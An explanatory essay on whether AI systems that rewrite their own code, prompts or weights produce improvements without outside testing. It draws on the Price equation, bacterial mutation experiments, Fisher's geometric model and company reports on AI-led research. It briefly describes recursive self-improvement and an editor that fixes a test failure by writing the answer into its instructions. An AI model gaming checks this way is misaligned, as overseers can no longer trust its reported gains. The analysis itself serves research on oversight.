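# Whether Self-Modifying AI Systems' Changes Are Biased Toward Improvement Without External Selection

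## What does it mean for a self-modification to be biased toward improvement?

An AI system modifies itself when it proposes or makes changes to its own or its successor's instructions, code, training process or weights. Systems that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do this because most of their parts are text and code, which these models write well. Suppose one of these systems rewrites part of itself and nobody tests the result. Should we expect the new version to be better, worse, or about the same?

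Self-modification has a *bias toward improvement* if all the changes a system would make, before any outside test or person has rejected some of them, would on average raise a stated measure. It is not obvious whether they would. A random change to a working program usually breaks it, while a good engineer's change usually helps. But good engineers also test their work, so it is hard to say how good their changes were before testing.

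The easiest part of a system to change is its instructions, the standing text that the model reads before each task. A coding system might add a line telling itself to run the tests before it reports a job as done. The system can also change its *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory so that it can act as an agent over many steps. For example, it might rewrite its file-search tool to show a line number with each match. It can change the data and code that train a model, for instance by writing worked arithmetic problems for its successor to learn from. Finally, it can change the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model produces. It might turn an article into study notes and train briefly on them, which shifts those numbers. This shift may alter behaviour unrelated to the article, and nobody can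 read it the way a person can read a bad instruction and delete it.

The *parent* is the system before a change, and the *child* is the system after it. The *editor* is whatever writes the change, which may be the parent itself or another model. Some children never run, for example because of a syntax error. The *viability* of the process is the share of attempted changes that yield a working system.

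### Proposal, selection and retention

Self-improvement of this kind has three steps: the editor proposes a change, a selection step keeps or discards it, and the system retains what was kept as the starting point for the next round. Selection is *external* when the outcome depends on a test, a person or an environment outside the system's control. It is *internal* when the system screens its own candidates before committing to one. A test suite that the system wrote or can edit counts as internal, because the system controls it.

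*When AI builds itself*, a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an exercise that includes all three steps. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The checks and the timer are external selection; if Claude thinks of two rewrites and drops one without running it, that is internal selection. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Better rewrites or more rounds with the timer could explain the increase, and we can't tell from the final figure how much each contributed.

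To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an editor writes five edits to the same parent that would change its score by −4, −3, −1, +1 and +2 points. Installing one at random would lose a point on average, but testing all five and keeping the best would gain 2 points. Even testing a random subset and keeping the best gives an expected gain of 0.6 points with two edits, 1.4 with three and 1.8 with four.

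If the editor goes on producing edits like these, ten rounds of keeping the best add 20 points, and the chart of scores looks exactly like the chart for an editor whose every edit adds 2. A rising score therefore does not show that the edits are good. The two editors come apart only when the testing stops: one keeps climbing by 2 points a round and the other starts to lose a point a round. (Evolutionary biologists face the same ambiguity, and the Price equation of 1970 is their standard way of splitting a change into its parts.)

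Internal selection can create a bias toward improvement. If the system drafts all five edits, rejects the three harmful ones on its own judgement, and installs one of the remaining two at random, its changes average +1.5. It then meets the definition above, even though its first drafts had no such bias. This seems right if the concern is what happens without outside checks, since it hardly matters whether the system improves its changes through drafting or screening. But screening can also do harm. If the system prefers its most ambitious draft, and that draft is the −4 edit, it would do better to choose at random.

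### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says AI systems make good changes to themselves could mean that the average edit helps, that edits target the fault that prompted them, that some edits help, or that edits are better than random ones.

The least demanding of these standards is that some edits help. The five edits in the example meet it, and a process needs nothing more if it can test edits accurately and with few resources. Random variation also meets it given enough tries, which is how biological evolution can produce improvements.

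Doing better than random changes is a weak standard in software. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, an early essay on self-reproducing software and machines, observed that random variation in the computer viruses of the time was almost always destructive. If random changes to a scaffold lower its score by 30 points on average, mostly because the modified version won't start, then an editor whose edits lower the score by 1 point on average beats chance by 29 points but still makes the scaffold worse on average.

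The claim about targets is about whether changes are *directed*, meaning that they repair the failure that prompted them more often than they repair the parent's other failures. A directed change can still lower the score. If a parent fails 20 items on a test of 100, an editor might look at one failure and write a fix that repairs it, repairs none of the other 19, and breaks three correct answers. The *net score change*, which is failures repaired minus correct answers broken as a share of all test items, is then −2%. A change can also help without being directed. An instruction to check every answer before giving it might repair five of the 20 failures, with the one that prompted it no more likely to be among them than any other.

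Only the claim that the average edit helps gives any justification for skipping the test. If the average edit helps, then some edits help, and the edits also beat random changes where random changes do harm. But neither of those results implies that the average edit helps. Even a positive average is weaker assurance than it sounds, because it can include a large loss. For example, ninety-nine edits worth +1 and one worth −60 average +0.39.

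### Better at what, and than what?

An edit that makes an agent work twice as long on each problem may raise its accuracy and double its running cost. Whether that is an improvement depends on the measure, so the measure has to be chosen first. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In the speed exercise, the measure includes correctness checks as well as the timer, because a program that does nothing would otherwise be the fastest.

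A *misspecified target* is a measure that differs from what a system's designers wanted, and a system can improve on one indefinitely. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a system that searches for improvements under such a target. Its measured performance keeps rising, but its true shortfall does not vanish, and extra search only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. Such a system has a bias toward improvement on the stated measure, a bias its designers may well not want. An edit can also fit the particular items it was scored on without improving performance on others. The usual guard against this is a *held-out test*, made of items that neither the editor nor the selection step has seen.

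The baseline matters about as much. The natural one is the parent, but researchers often compare against the original system many rounds back, a random change, or a person's work. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup is relative to the starting code. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup, so Mythos Preview's speedup is 13 times that person's. Anthropic also took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. As Anthropic points out, the baseline here is people about to go wrong, so the result does not show that the model's judgement is better than theirs in general.

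### Earlier versions of the question

Biologists debated a version of this question long before AI systems existed. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to the virus that selects among them or independently of it. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea to creative thought, which he proposed works by blind variation and selective retention, in which the mind produces variants without knowing which will succeed and keeps the ones that do. He attributed apparent foresight to knowledge gained from earlier rounds of trial and selection.

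The theory remained controversial for half a century. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) suggested that this was because neither side had properly defined "blindness" or "creativity". It described each idea by how likely the thinker is to produce it, how useful it is, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. These quantities carry over fairly well to edits. An editor is biased toward improvement when the edits it is likely to write are mostly useful. Being able to tell in advance which edits are useful is a separate ability, and internal selection depends on it.

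Gabora (2013) rejected the whole framework as an account of creativity. When an artist makes a series of sketches, each one changes the standard by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches are not alternatives in a single generation from which one is selected. Coding agents often work like this. They write a draft, run it, read the error message and revise, so the fifth draft descends from the first. The five-edit example leaves out this dependence. One way around the objection is to count a single change at the point where the system commits to it and treat everything earlier as part of the proposal. But if the error messages came from somebody else's test, the proposal already contains outside information, and the same editor might do worse without it.

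Discussions of machines that improve machines usually start with the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A process in which improved AI systems produce further improvements to AI systems is now called *recursive self-improvement*. Good's argument holds even if only some of the machine's designs are better, as long as something selects those, so it doesn't require the average design to be better.

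Farmer and Belin came closer to the question about proposals. They expected artificial organisms to evolve in a Lamarckian way, passing on traits acquired during their lives. Human culture already works like this, and they argued that it changes much faster than genes do partly because its innovations come from "conscious design rather than random guessing". People would edit the organisms' genomes at first, and later the organisms would edit their own. But whoever does the editing, they wrote, must be able to anticipate the effects of a change. This is hard because genes act together, so the effect of altering one depends on the rest, and small changes easily break conventional programs. Design is therefore better than guessing to the extent that the designer can predict what an edit will do, including its side effects.

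Lo and Zhao formally model this old contrast and add what they call agent-directed evolution, in which individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Individuals that generate more variants adapt faster. That extra speed comes from internal selection, so a system can direct its own evolution quite effectively even if the variants it first generates are mediocre.

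### How much of AI development AI systems now do

By autumn 2026 the question had become a practical one for AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. At OpenAI, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026).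 Its November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), adds that agents now finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, though people are still central to the work.

These shares of labour don't show how good the changes would be if nobody sorted them, and at both companies somebody does. OpenAI states that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. People also supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent only for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the industry, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated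 AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and no systematic reporting on how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Outsiders with better access have not been able to provide this information publicly. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

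## How can better proposals be told apart from better selection?

A chart of rising scores combines the effect of the edits with the effect of the testing. The two can be separated using a record that lists every child with its parent and both their scores. George Price's equation does this by splitting the change in a population's average into two parts.

### The Price equation

The *selection term* is the part of the change in the average score that arises because some members of the population leave more descendants than others. If high scorers leave more, the average rises even when every child is an exact copy of its parent. The *transmission term* is the part that arises because children differ from their parents. In self-modifying agents, edits cause these differences, so the transmission term is the average effect of an edit, which is the bias toward improvement we want to measure.

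In symbols, suppose that parent i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and scores zᵢ. Let q′ᵢ be the share of the next generation that descends from parent i, and let z′ᵢ be the average score of those descendants. The population's average is Σ qᵢzᵢ before the change and Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ after it. To get from one to the other, Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, adds and subtracts Σ q′ᵢzᵢ, which is the average the next generation would have if every child scored exactly what its parent did. The result is:

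change in average = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the selection term and the second is the transmission term.

Two agents score 40 and 60 and each make up half the population, so the average is 50. If the better agent leaves three quarters of the descendants, the selection term is (¼ − ½) × 40 + (¾ − ½) × 60, or +5. If edits also lower scores by 2 points on average, whichever agent they start from, the transmission term is −2 and the new average is 53. If instead both agents leave equally many descendants and each edit adds 3 points, the selection term is zero, the transmission term is +3, and the new average is again 53, although edits are harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

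Gains can be wrongly attributed to the edits in two ways. The first is to treat the whole transmission term as their effect. That term covers everything that isn't selection, and Frank's examples of what it might include mention a lightning strike. If a company switches to a stronger language model halfway through a run, the resulting gain also counts as transmission and can be mistaken for an effect of the edits. The second is to leave out the rejected children. Suppose one parent has ten children and a test keeps the best. If the record includes only the parent and the survivor, the whole gain appears as transmission, because with one parent there can be no selection among parents. Applying the equation twice fixes this, first from the parent to all ten children and then from the ten children to the survivor. Children that never run should also be recorded, either with a score of zero or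 in a separate figure for viability.

The equation is an identity, true of any two populations with links between them. Some biologists dismiss it as a tautology for this reason, but Frank defends it as a useful way to rearrange what we know. An identity is enough to separate edits from testing, but it can't make predictions on its own. If the transmission term is −2 in this generation, we can't infer anything about the next one. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the same two terms and needs further assumptions to draw conclusions about many generations. Harris also points out that in biology the transmission term usually lowers fitness, because most mutations are harmful. Whether it is positive or negative for AI editors is an open question.

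### How far selection can go alone

Suppose the effects of edits follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points. The best of ten edits is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a gain of about 9 points. The expected gain is 3.4 points for the best of two edits, 15 for the best of a hundred and 19 for the best of a thousand, so going from ten edits to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

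The spread in the quality of an editor's edits matters as much as the number of tries. For example, an erratic editor's edits might average −2 points with a spread of 6, while a careful editor's average +1 with a spread of 1. If a perfect test picks the best of ten tries, the erratic editor gains about 7 points and the careful one about 2.5. Without a test, the erratic editor loses an average of 2 points per edit and the careful one gains 1. Selection can therefore reverse the ranking of editors.

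Noise in any real test takes away part of the gain from selection. If the random error in each measurement has the same standard deviation as the edits' real effects, 6 points, then the best-looking of ten edits will appear to gain about 13 points but really gain about 6.5, because it was chosen partly for a lucky error. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, estimated the noise and the real spread from the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and a benchmark helps decide which of them become parents. The measured effects of edits had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and the noise had a standard deviation of perhaps 3.3. Subtracting the variances leaves a real standard deviation of about 6.4. With those figures, the best-looking of ten edits would appear to gain 11 points and really gain almost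 9.

Imperfect inheritance reduces the gain further. In the same run, a parent that scored 10 points above another had children that scored only about 6.5 points higher. At that rate, the +5 from selection in the two-agent example shrinks to +3.25, and the missing 1.75 points appear as a negative transmission term even if the edits do no harm on average. Part of the shortfall is again noise, because a parent with a lucky score tends to have children with ordinary ones. Rescoring the chosen parents and measuring the edits against the new scores removes this part.

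### The Luria-Delbrück fluctuation test

The Price equation measures how much the edits contribute, but not whether they respond to the problem at hand. The classic experiment on that question used bacteria. When a virus destroys a bacterial culture, a few resistant cells often survive and regrow. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, tested whether contact with the virus makes cells resistant or whether some cells were resistant already. Examining the survivors doesn't settle this, because their offspring are resistant in both cases.

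Luria and Delbrück started many separate cultures of *E. coli*, each from a few hundred cells at most, so that virus-resistant cells were very unlikely to be among them. They grew the cultures without any virus until each held hundreds of millions of cells or more. Then they spread the cells on plates covered in virus and counted the colonies that survived.

If contact with the virus produces resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, and the counts from similar cultures should differ only by chance. Their variance should roughly equal their mean, as in a Poisson distribution. If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the counts depend heavily on when each mutation occurs. A cell that mutates eight doublings before the virus arrives leaves 256 resistant descendants, while one that mutates two doublings before leaves four. Most cultures should therefore have few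 resistant cells, and an occasional culture should have a huge number. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine that usually returns less than the player puts in but occasionally pays a jackpot.

They first checked that their counting method did not add variation of its own. Ten samples from a single culture gave a mean of 16.7 colonies and a variance of 15, as expected from random sampling. Counts from separate cultures varied far more. In one experiment with 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant cells, 17 had one and four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with that mean, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had no resistant cells. The mutations had therefore happened before they added the virus.

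Luria and Delbrück acknowledged that this result holds for one strain and one virus. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, add that the strain happened to lack a working CRISPR-Cas system, a defence that lets bacteria store fragments of viral DNA after an encounter and pass them on to their descendants. By one estimate, about half of bacteria have such a system, and the results would have been harder to interpret if this strain had one. So even in bacteria, the answer depends on the mechanism that produces the variation.

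### The dispute over directed mutation

The virus killed sensitive cells quickly, which gave them little chance to respond. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues tried a slower threat, starvation. They put bacteria that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. Mutants that could digest it kept appearing after the cells reached the plates, and Cairns suggested that the cells might produce these mutations more often because the mutations would help them.

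Later experiments pointed to explanations that need no foresight, summarized in *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (Frenoy and Bonhoeffer, 2018). Starvation may raise the mutation rate across the whole genome. Alternatively, cells with extra copies of the faulty gene may grow slightly, since the gene still works a little, and each extra copy is another place where the repairing mutation can occur. Biologists disagreed about which explanation is right, but in both the mutations are random. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) notes that the bacteria also acquired many useless mutations, which counts against the idea that they were aiming at the useful one.

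An increase in useful changes after a problem appears is weak evidence that the changes are aimed at that problem, because changes of every kind may have increased. An AI editor that has just seen a failure might rewrite more of the program than usual, and so repair more failures of all sorts. To detect aim, we have to compare the increase in repairs of the problem that prompted the changes with the increase in repairs of other problems.

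### A randomized test for AI agents

He's test makes this comparison within a single child. It begins with a parent that has attempted a set of tasks and failed some of them. The experimenter, or the program that runs the loop, draws one of these failures at random and shows it to the editor. This failure is the target. The editor writes a change, and the child attempts the target along with the parent's other failures and the tasks that the parent got right. For each child, directedness is then:

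d = Y(e) − average of Y(t) over the parent's other failures t

Here e is the target, and Y is 1 for a task that the child solves and 0 for a task that it fails. The directedness of an editor is the average of d over many changes. The net score change comes from the same child:

Δ = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / N

where N is the number of tasks in the set.

In the earlier example, the parent fails 20 tasks out of 100. The edit that repairs only its target and breaks three correct answers has d = 1, the highest possible value, even though it lowers the score. The instruction to check every answer repairs the same five failures whichever one the editor saw. The target is one of those five a quarter of the time, and then d = 1 − 4/19, or 0.79. The rest of the time, d = −5/19, or −0.26. The average of d is therefore exactly zero, as it should be for an edit that does not depend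 on the target.

The random draw makes the comparison fair. If the editor could choose its target, it might choose an easy one, and the target's repair rate would exceed the others' for that reason alone. Some failures also disappear when the agent tries again. With a random draw, easy and unstable failures are as likely to be the target as any other failure, so nobody has to estimate how hard or noisy each task is.

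### The e-value and its threshold of 20

To decide whether an observed difference could be due to chance, He uses an *e-value*, which can be understood as the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, at each modification, that the child will repair its target. If targets make no difference, the probability of this repair is q, the share of all the parent's failures, including the target, that the child repairs. After each modification, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − q), where y is 1 if the child repaired the target and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. If there is no directedness, the bets are fair, so the expected amount of money stays at one dollar.

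Suppose that each child repairs a quarter of its parent's failures and that the stake is 0.5. A repaired target multiplies the money by 1.375, and an unrepaired one multiplies it by 0.875. If seeing the failure doesn't change the target's chance of repair, the money tends to shrink slowly. If seeing the failure doubles that chance to one half, the money grows by about 10% per modification and typically passes 20 dollars after a little over 30 modifications. Since nobody knows the best stake in advance, the test divides the starting dollar among a range of stakes and adds up the results.

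The threshold of 20 corresponds to the usual 5% standard of evidence. The reasoning is the same as for gamblers who each start with one dollar, make fair bets, and stop if they reach 20. On average, at most one in 20 can get there. Otherwise the winners alone would hold more than a dollar for every gambler who started, and fair bets can't produce that on average. Likewise, an editor with no directedness has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching an e-value of 20. The guarantee holds no matter when the researcher stops. It also holds when earlier results influence which agents become parents later, as they normally do in a self-improving system. Many standard tests rely on approximations in that situation.

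An e-value below 20 is not evidence that directedness is absent, since the run may have been too short or the effect too small to detect. The test detected no directedness in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, but it did detect directedness when a small model revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had gotten wrong and the correct answer.

### Useful edits that the test misses

Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks because it prints every answer in the wrong format. The editor sees one of these failures, finds the cause and fixes it, and the child solves all 20. The diagnosis was right and the score rose by 20 points, but directedness is 1 − 1, or zero, because any of the 20 failures would have led to the same edit. An excellent editor can therefore have low directedness when most of the parent's failures share a cause.

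It is also compatible with a good diagnosis that the editor can't act on. If an agent fails because its language model doesn't know enough chemistry, an editor that can change only the scaffold may describe the problem accurately but be unable to fix it.

He adds a measure between these extremes, *category-level spread*, which is the repair rate of other failures in the target's category minus the rate for failures elsewhere. Suppose the editor sees one failed date question and fixes how the agent handles dates. That edit would score well on this measure even if it helped all date questions equally.

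High directedness doesn't guarantee a better agent. An editor that sees the correct answer could write it into the agent's instructions, which fixes the target but teaches the agent nothing. The measure d also leaves out correct answers that the edit broke. It can help explain the average net score change by showing whether the editor used what it saw, but it can't replace that average.

### Simpler designs

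An experimenter can also remove selection by accepting every edit. After K edits, the score is the starting score plus the sum of the K effects and the error in the final measurement, so a steady rise or fall reflects the edits themselves. Detecting a bias this way can take many edits. If the effects of single edits have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average effect over 25 edits still has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too large to detect a true bias of +1 point. The experimenter also has to discard children that don't run, because they can't produce further edits, and this brings back a weak form of selection.

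Another approach keeps the selection step the same and replaces the editor. Comparing an editor with random edits tests whether it beats chance. Comparing it with a fixed editor, usually the original agent, tests whether agents become better editors as they improve. This comparison is only fair if both editors get the same number of attempts. Even then, the fixed editor may do worse because the code it works on looks less and less like its own. That could reduce the share of its edits that work without making the working ones any worse.

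Giving the editor false information about what failed, while keeping everything else the same, tests whether the content of the feedback matters. If the final scores are just as good, the editor's understanding of the failures can't explain the gain. Melcer and colleagues tried this in 2025 with methods that automatically rewrite a model's instructions. According to He, deliberately wrong labels worked about as well as correct ones, and Melcer and colleagues attributed the gains to generic advice in the rewriting prompts and to selection on a validation set.

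The easiest approach is for developers to leave the system unchanged and report the candidates before screening as well as after. Suppose ten candidates change the score by −1 point on average, and the one selected appears to gain 7 points but gains only 5 on a held-out test. The bias of the edits is then −1, selection added 6 points, and the 2-point difference between the tests was luck or a fit to the particular test items. If the system discarded some drafts before submitting any candidates, the −1 already includes the effect of that internal selection, which developers could measure only with a log of the drafts.

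## Why would a system's changes be better than random ones?

We need to know how often random changes help before we can judge whether a system's own changes are better. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, gave the standard account in 1930. He compared an organism to a slightly out-of-focus microscope. A tiny random turn of one knob has almost an even chance of sharpening the image, but large random turns of many knobs will almost certainly blur it.

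### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher's model represents a system as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait that affects its performance. One point is the optimum, and performance falls with distance from it. A system at distance z from the optimum takes a random step of length r, and the step helps if it brings the system closer to the optimum.

A step at right angles to the direction of the optimum increases the distance, just as a straight path that touches a circle leads away from its centre. To make up for this, a step has to carry the system more than r²/2z towards the optimum. But when there are many dimensions, nearly all directions are close to right angles to the one that matters, so a random step typically moves the system only about r/√n towards the optimum or away from it. The ratio of these two lengths is x = r√n/2z. For large n, the probability that the step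 helps is about

1 − Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, conclude from this formula that steps must be much shorter than the distance to the optimum to have a real chance of helping.

For example, suppose r is 0.1 and z is 1. With 100 dimensions, x is 0.5 and about 31% of random steps help. With 10,000 dimensions, x is 5 and only about three in ten million help.

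Shorter steps succeed more often, and the chance of success approaches 50% as their length approaches zero. Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very many tiny changes. But tiny changes bring tiny benefits, which a population easily loses by chance. The geneticist Motoo Kimura therefore concluded that changes of intermediate size matter most, as Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. Developers who test AI agents have a similar problem, because they can't distinguish a tiny gain from none on a noisy benchmark.

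Nichol and colleagues also describe a "cost of complexity", which H. Allen Orr derived from the model. Adaptation slows at least in proportion to the number of traits, though it slows less if each change affects only some of them. Well-organized software is modular in this way. A change to an agent's file-search tool need not affect its arithmetic, but a change to its weights could affect both.

Even when 31% of random steps help, the average step does harm. Suppose the score is minus half the squared distance to the optimum. A random step of length r then lowers the score by r²/2 on average, a result that *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses in its own version of Fisher's model. For steps of length 0.1, the average loss is 0.005, whatever the number of dimensions. But the effects of individual steps vary less as dimensions are added, with a standard deviation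 of 0.01 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in 10,000. Keeping the best of ten steps therefore gains about 0.01 in 100 dimensions, while in 10,000 even the best of a thousand is expected to lose almost 0.002. Even a perfect test can't help much if the editor almost never produces an improvement.

Random edits do more damage to real programs than Fisher's smooth hill suggests, because many stop the program from running at all. The length of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the program's behaviour. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) points out that changing one comparison in a trading program can alter nearly every trade it makes, while a much longer rewrite can leave its behaviour unchanged.

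### Slope and curvature

A more general version of the argument doesn't need a single optimum. Near the current system, any smooth score can be approximated by its slope and its curvature, which gives

expected gain ≈ g · μ + ½ tr(HC)

Here g is the gradient, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest, and μ is the average step that the editor takes. H is the matrix of curvatures, C is the covariance matrix of the steps, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (There is a further term, ½ μᵀHμ, which is negligible when the average step is short.)

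If an editor has no preferred direction, its uphill and downhill steps cancel, so μ and the first term are both zero. The remaining second term is negative wherever the surface curves down more than it curves up. This is normal near a peak, and a system that engineers have already tuned is probably near one. A very bad system can be an exception. For example, random changes can't lower the score of an agent that already scores zero on a benchmark, and they occasionally raise it.

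A system that already works fairly well needs some information about which direction is better for its changes to be biased toward improvement, but it may not need much. In Fisher's model, a step of length r taken at distance z from the optimum helps if the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum is more than r/(2z). With r = 0.1 and z = 1, the threshold is 0.05, so a step breaks even when its component toward the optimum is only 5% of its length.

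However, the threshold rises as the system improves. At z = 0.1, a step of the same length needs a cosine above 0.5. An editor whose steps always have a cosine of 0.2 improves the system at first, but makes it worse once it is within 0.25 of the optimum. To keep improving the system, the editor has to take shorter steps or aim better.

Some evidence suggests that step size matters in practice. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models as editors on eight tasks, including route planning, equation discovery and prompt writing. Models that made larger changes tended to finish with worse results. This association disappeared after accounting for how often an edited candidate beat the one it came from, which suggests that large changes hurt because they succeed less often. A selection step kept the best candidates throughout these runs,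 so the results show which models give selection better candidates to choose from, but not how the models would perform without selection.

### Where the information could come from

A language model is trained on a great deal of code, manuals, bug reports and research papers. People mostly publish code that works, and methods that fail tend to drop out of textbooks, so this material has already been through a long process of selection. The trained model can write valid code, avoid common mistakes and suggest methods that have worked elsewhere, such as storing a result instead of computing it twice. Its apparent foresight comes from earlier trials, as in Donald Campbell's account of creative thought, but people ran most of those trials.

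Human text contains little about the particular system being changed, and its general advice runs out. A program only needs to start storing its results once, for example. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services, with 64 proposals per run. The best score rose little after the first few proposals when the model only wrote new programs, but it kept rising when the model revised programs selected from earlier rounds. Both methods used the same model and the same rule for picking the final program, so the additional gains came from feedback, selection and having earlier programs to build on.

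Zhang and colleagues similarly found that new best scores came mostly in early rounds. This is limited evidence that a model's knowledge runs out, because new bests become rarer as any search goes on, even a purely random one.

A second source of information is the system itself. If a log shows that an agent spends 80% of its time in one function, that function is a good place to look for a speedup, and nobody could have learned this from a textbook. Error messages can narrow the search in the same way, though how much editors actually use them is an empirical question. A system that can run its own code, or prove properties of it, can also reject bad drafts before committing to a change.

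Code and logs describe the system as it is, but the editor has to predict how it will behave after a change. This is hardest when parts interact. When the editor is changing weights, it has hardly anything to read. The information may also become less useful as the system improves, because failures with obvious causes tend to be fixed first, leaving the ones that earlier edits couldn't repair. If the system has rewritten itself many times, its code may no longer resemble anything in the editor's training data.

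A third possibility is to train the editor on the results of edits. Siper and colleagues did this for programs that trade financial futures. Edits that improve a program are rare, so they created examples by making random edits to good programs, keeping the edits that lowered performance, and reversing them. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on about 13,500 of these reversed edits, together with examples of translating between plain English and the programs' specialized language. Further training taught it to control how far an edit changes a program's behaviour.

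Siper and colleagues compared three editors: the trained model, the same model without this training, and a hand-designed random mutation operator, which changes pieces of a program's syntax tree. Each editor ran in 36 searches of 1,000 evaluations. They measured the Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk.

| Editor | Average score on the data used for selection | Average score on held-out data |
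|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Random syntax-tree mutation | 1.19 | 0.35 |
| Trained language model | 1.44 | 0.45 |

The untrained model did far worse than random mutation, probably in part because it had never seen the specialized language. General knowledge of code was not enough to beat random mutation here, but training on the results of edits was. Because selection ran throughout, the scores reflect the combined effect of the editors and the selection step. The rate of catastrophic edits, those that lowered the program's Sharpe ratio by more than one point, does measure single edits. It was 9% for the trained model and 14% for random mutation. The lower rate makes the trained model better than random, but it doesn't show that the model's average edit improves the program.

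This kind of training uses the results of past tests to make a system more likely to propose good changes, so the improvement still depends on testing, but the testing happens earlier. SEAL, a 2025 method in which a language model learns to write its own training data, is based on a similar idea. The weakness of such training is that it draws on particular systems. An editor trained to reverse random damage can repair a damaged program, but that skill may be of little use for a program whose flaws have other causes, or for one that is already better than any in its training data.

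### Language models against random mutation

The most direct way to test whether a language model's knowledge helps is to replace the model with a random operator and change nothing else. *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE* (Suwandi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for kernels. A kernel is a formula for how similar an unknown function's values should be at two different inputs, and a good kernel helps an optimizer find the function's maximum in fewer trials. The paper's method, CAKE, starts with six basic kernels. In each round, GPT-4o-mini combines pairs of kernels by addition or multiplication, and sometimes swaps one part for another. CAKE then scores each kernel, rewarding fit to the data and penalizing complexity.

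Scores rose after one round of the model's edits, and after five and ten rounds they were higher still and closer together. Scores rose more slowly and stayed more spread out with random recombination or the operators of a standard genetic algorithm.

CAKE normally chooses parents according to their scores and keeps only the ten best kernels after each round, and Suwandi and colleagues do not mention switching this off for the comparison. Improvement in the later rounds could therefore come from either the edits or the selection. In the first round, the default settings add five or six new kernels to the original six, so keeping the best ten removes only one or two, and most of the early shift probably comes from the edits. But kernels are an easy case, because they can be combined more safely than the parts of most programs. The sum of two kernels can usually fit the data at least as well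 as either one, since the fitting procedure can reduce the weight of the part that doesn't help.

A second comparison used 60 tasks of tuning machine-learning models, scored so that lower is better. The full CAKE method scored 1.04, the genetic algorithm 2.70 and random combination 6.80. The full method selects kernels by both their fit and how promising a next trial each one suggests. When CAKE selected kernels by fit alone, it scored 3.02, slightly worse than the genetic algorithm. So the language model beat random combination under both selection rules, but it beat the genetic algorithm only under the better one.

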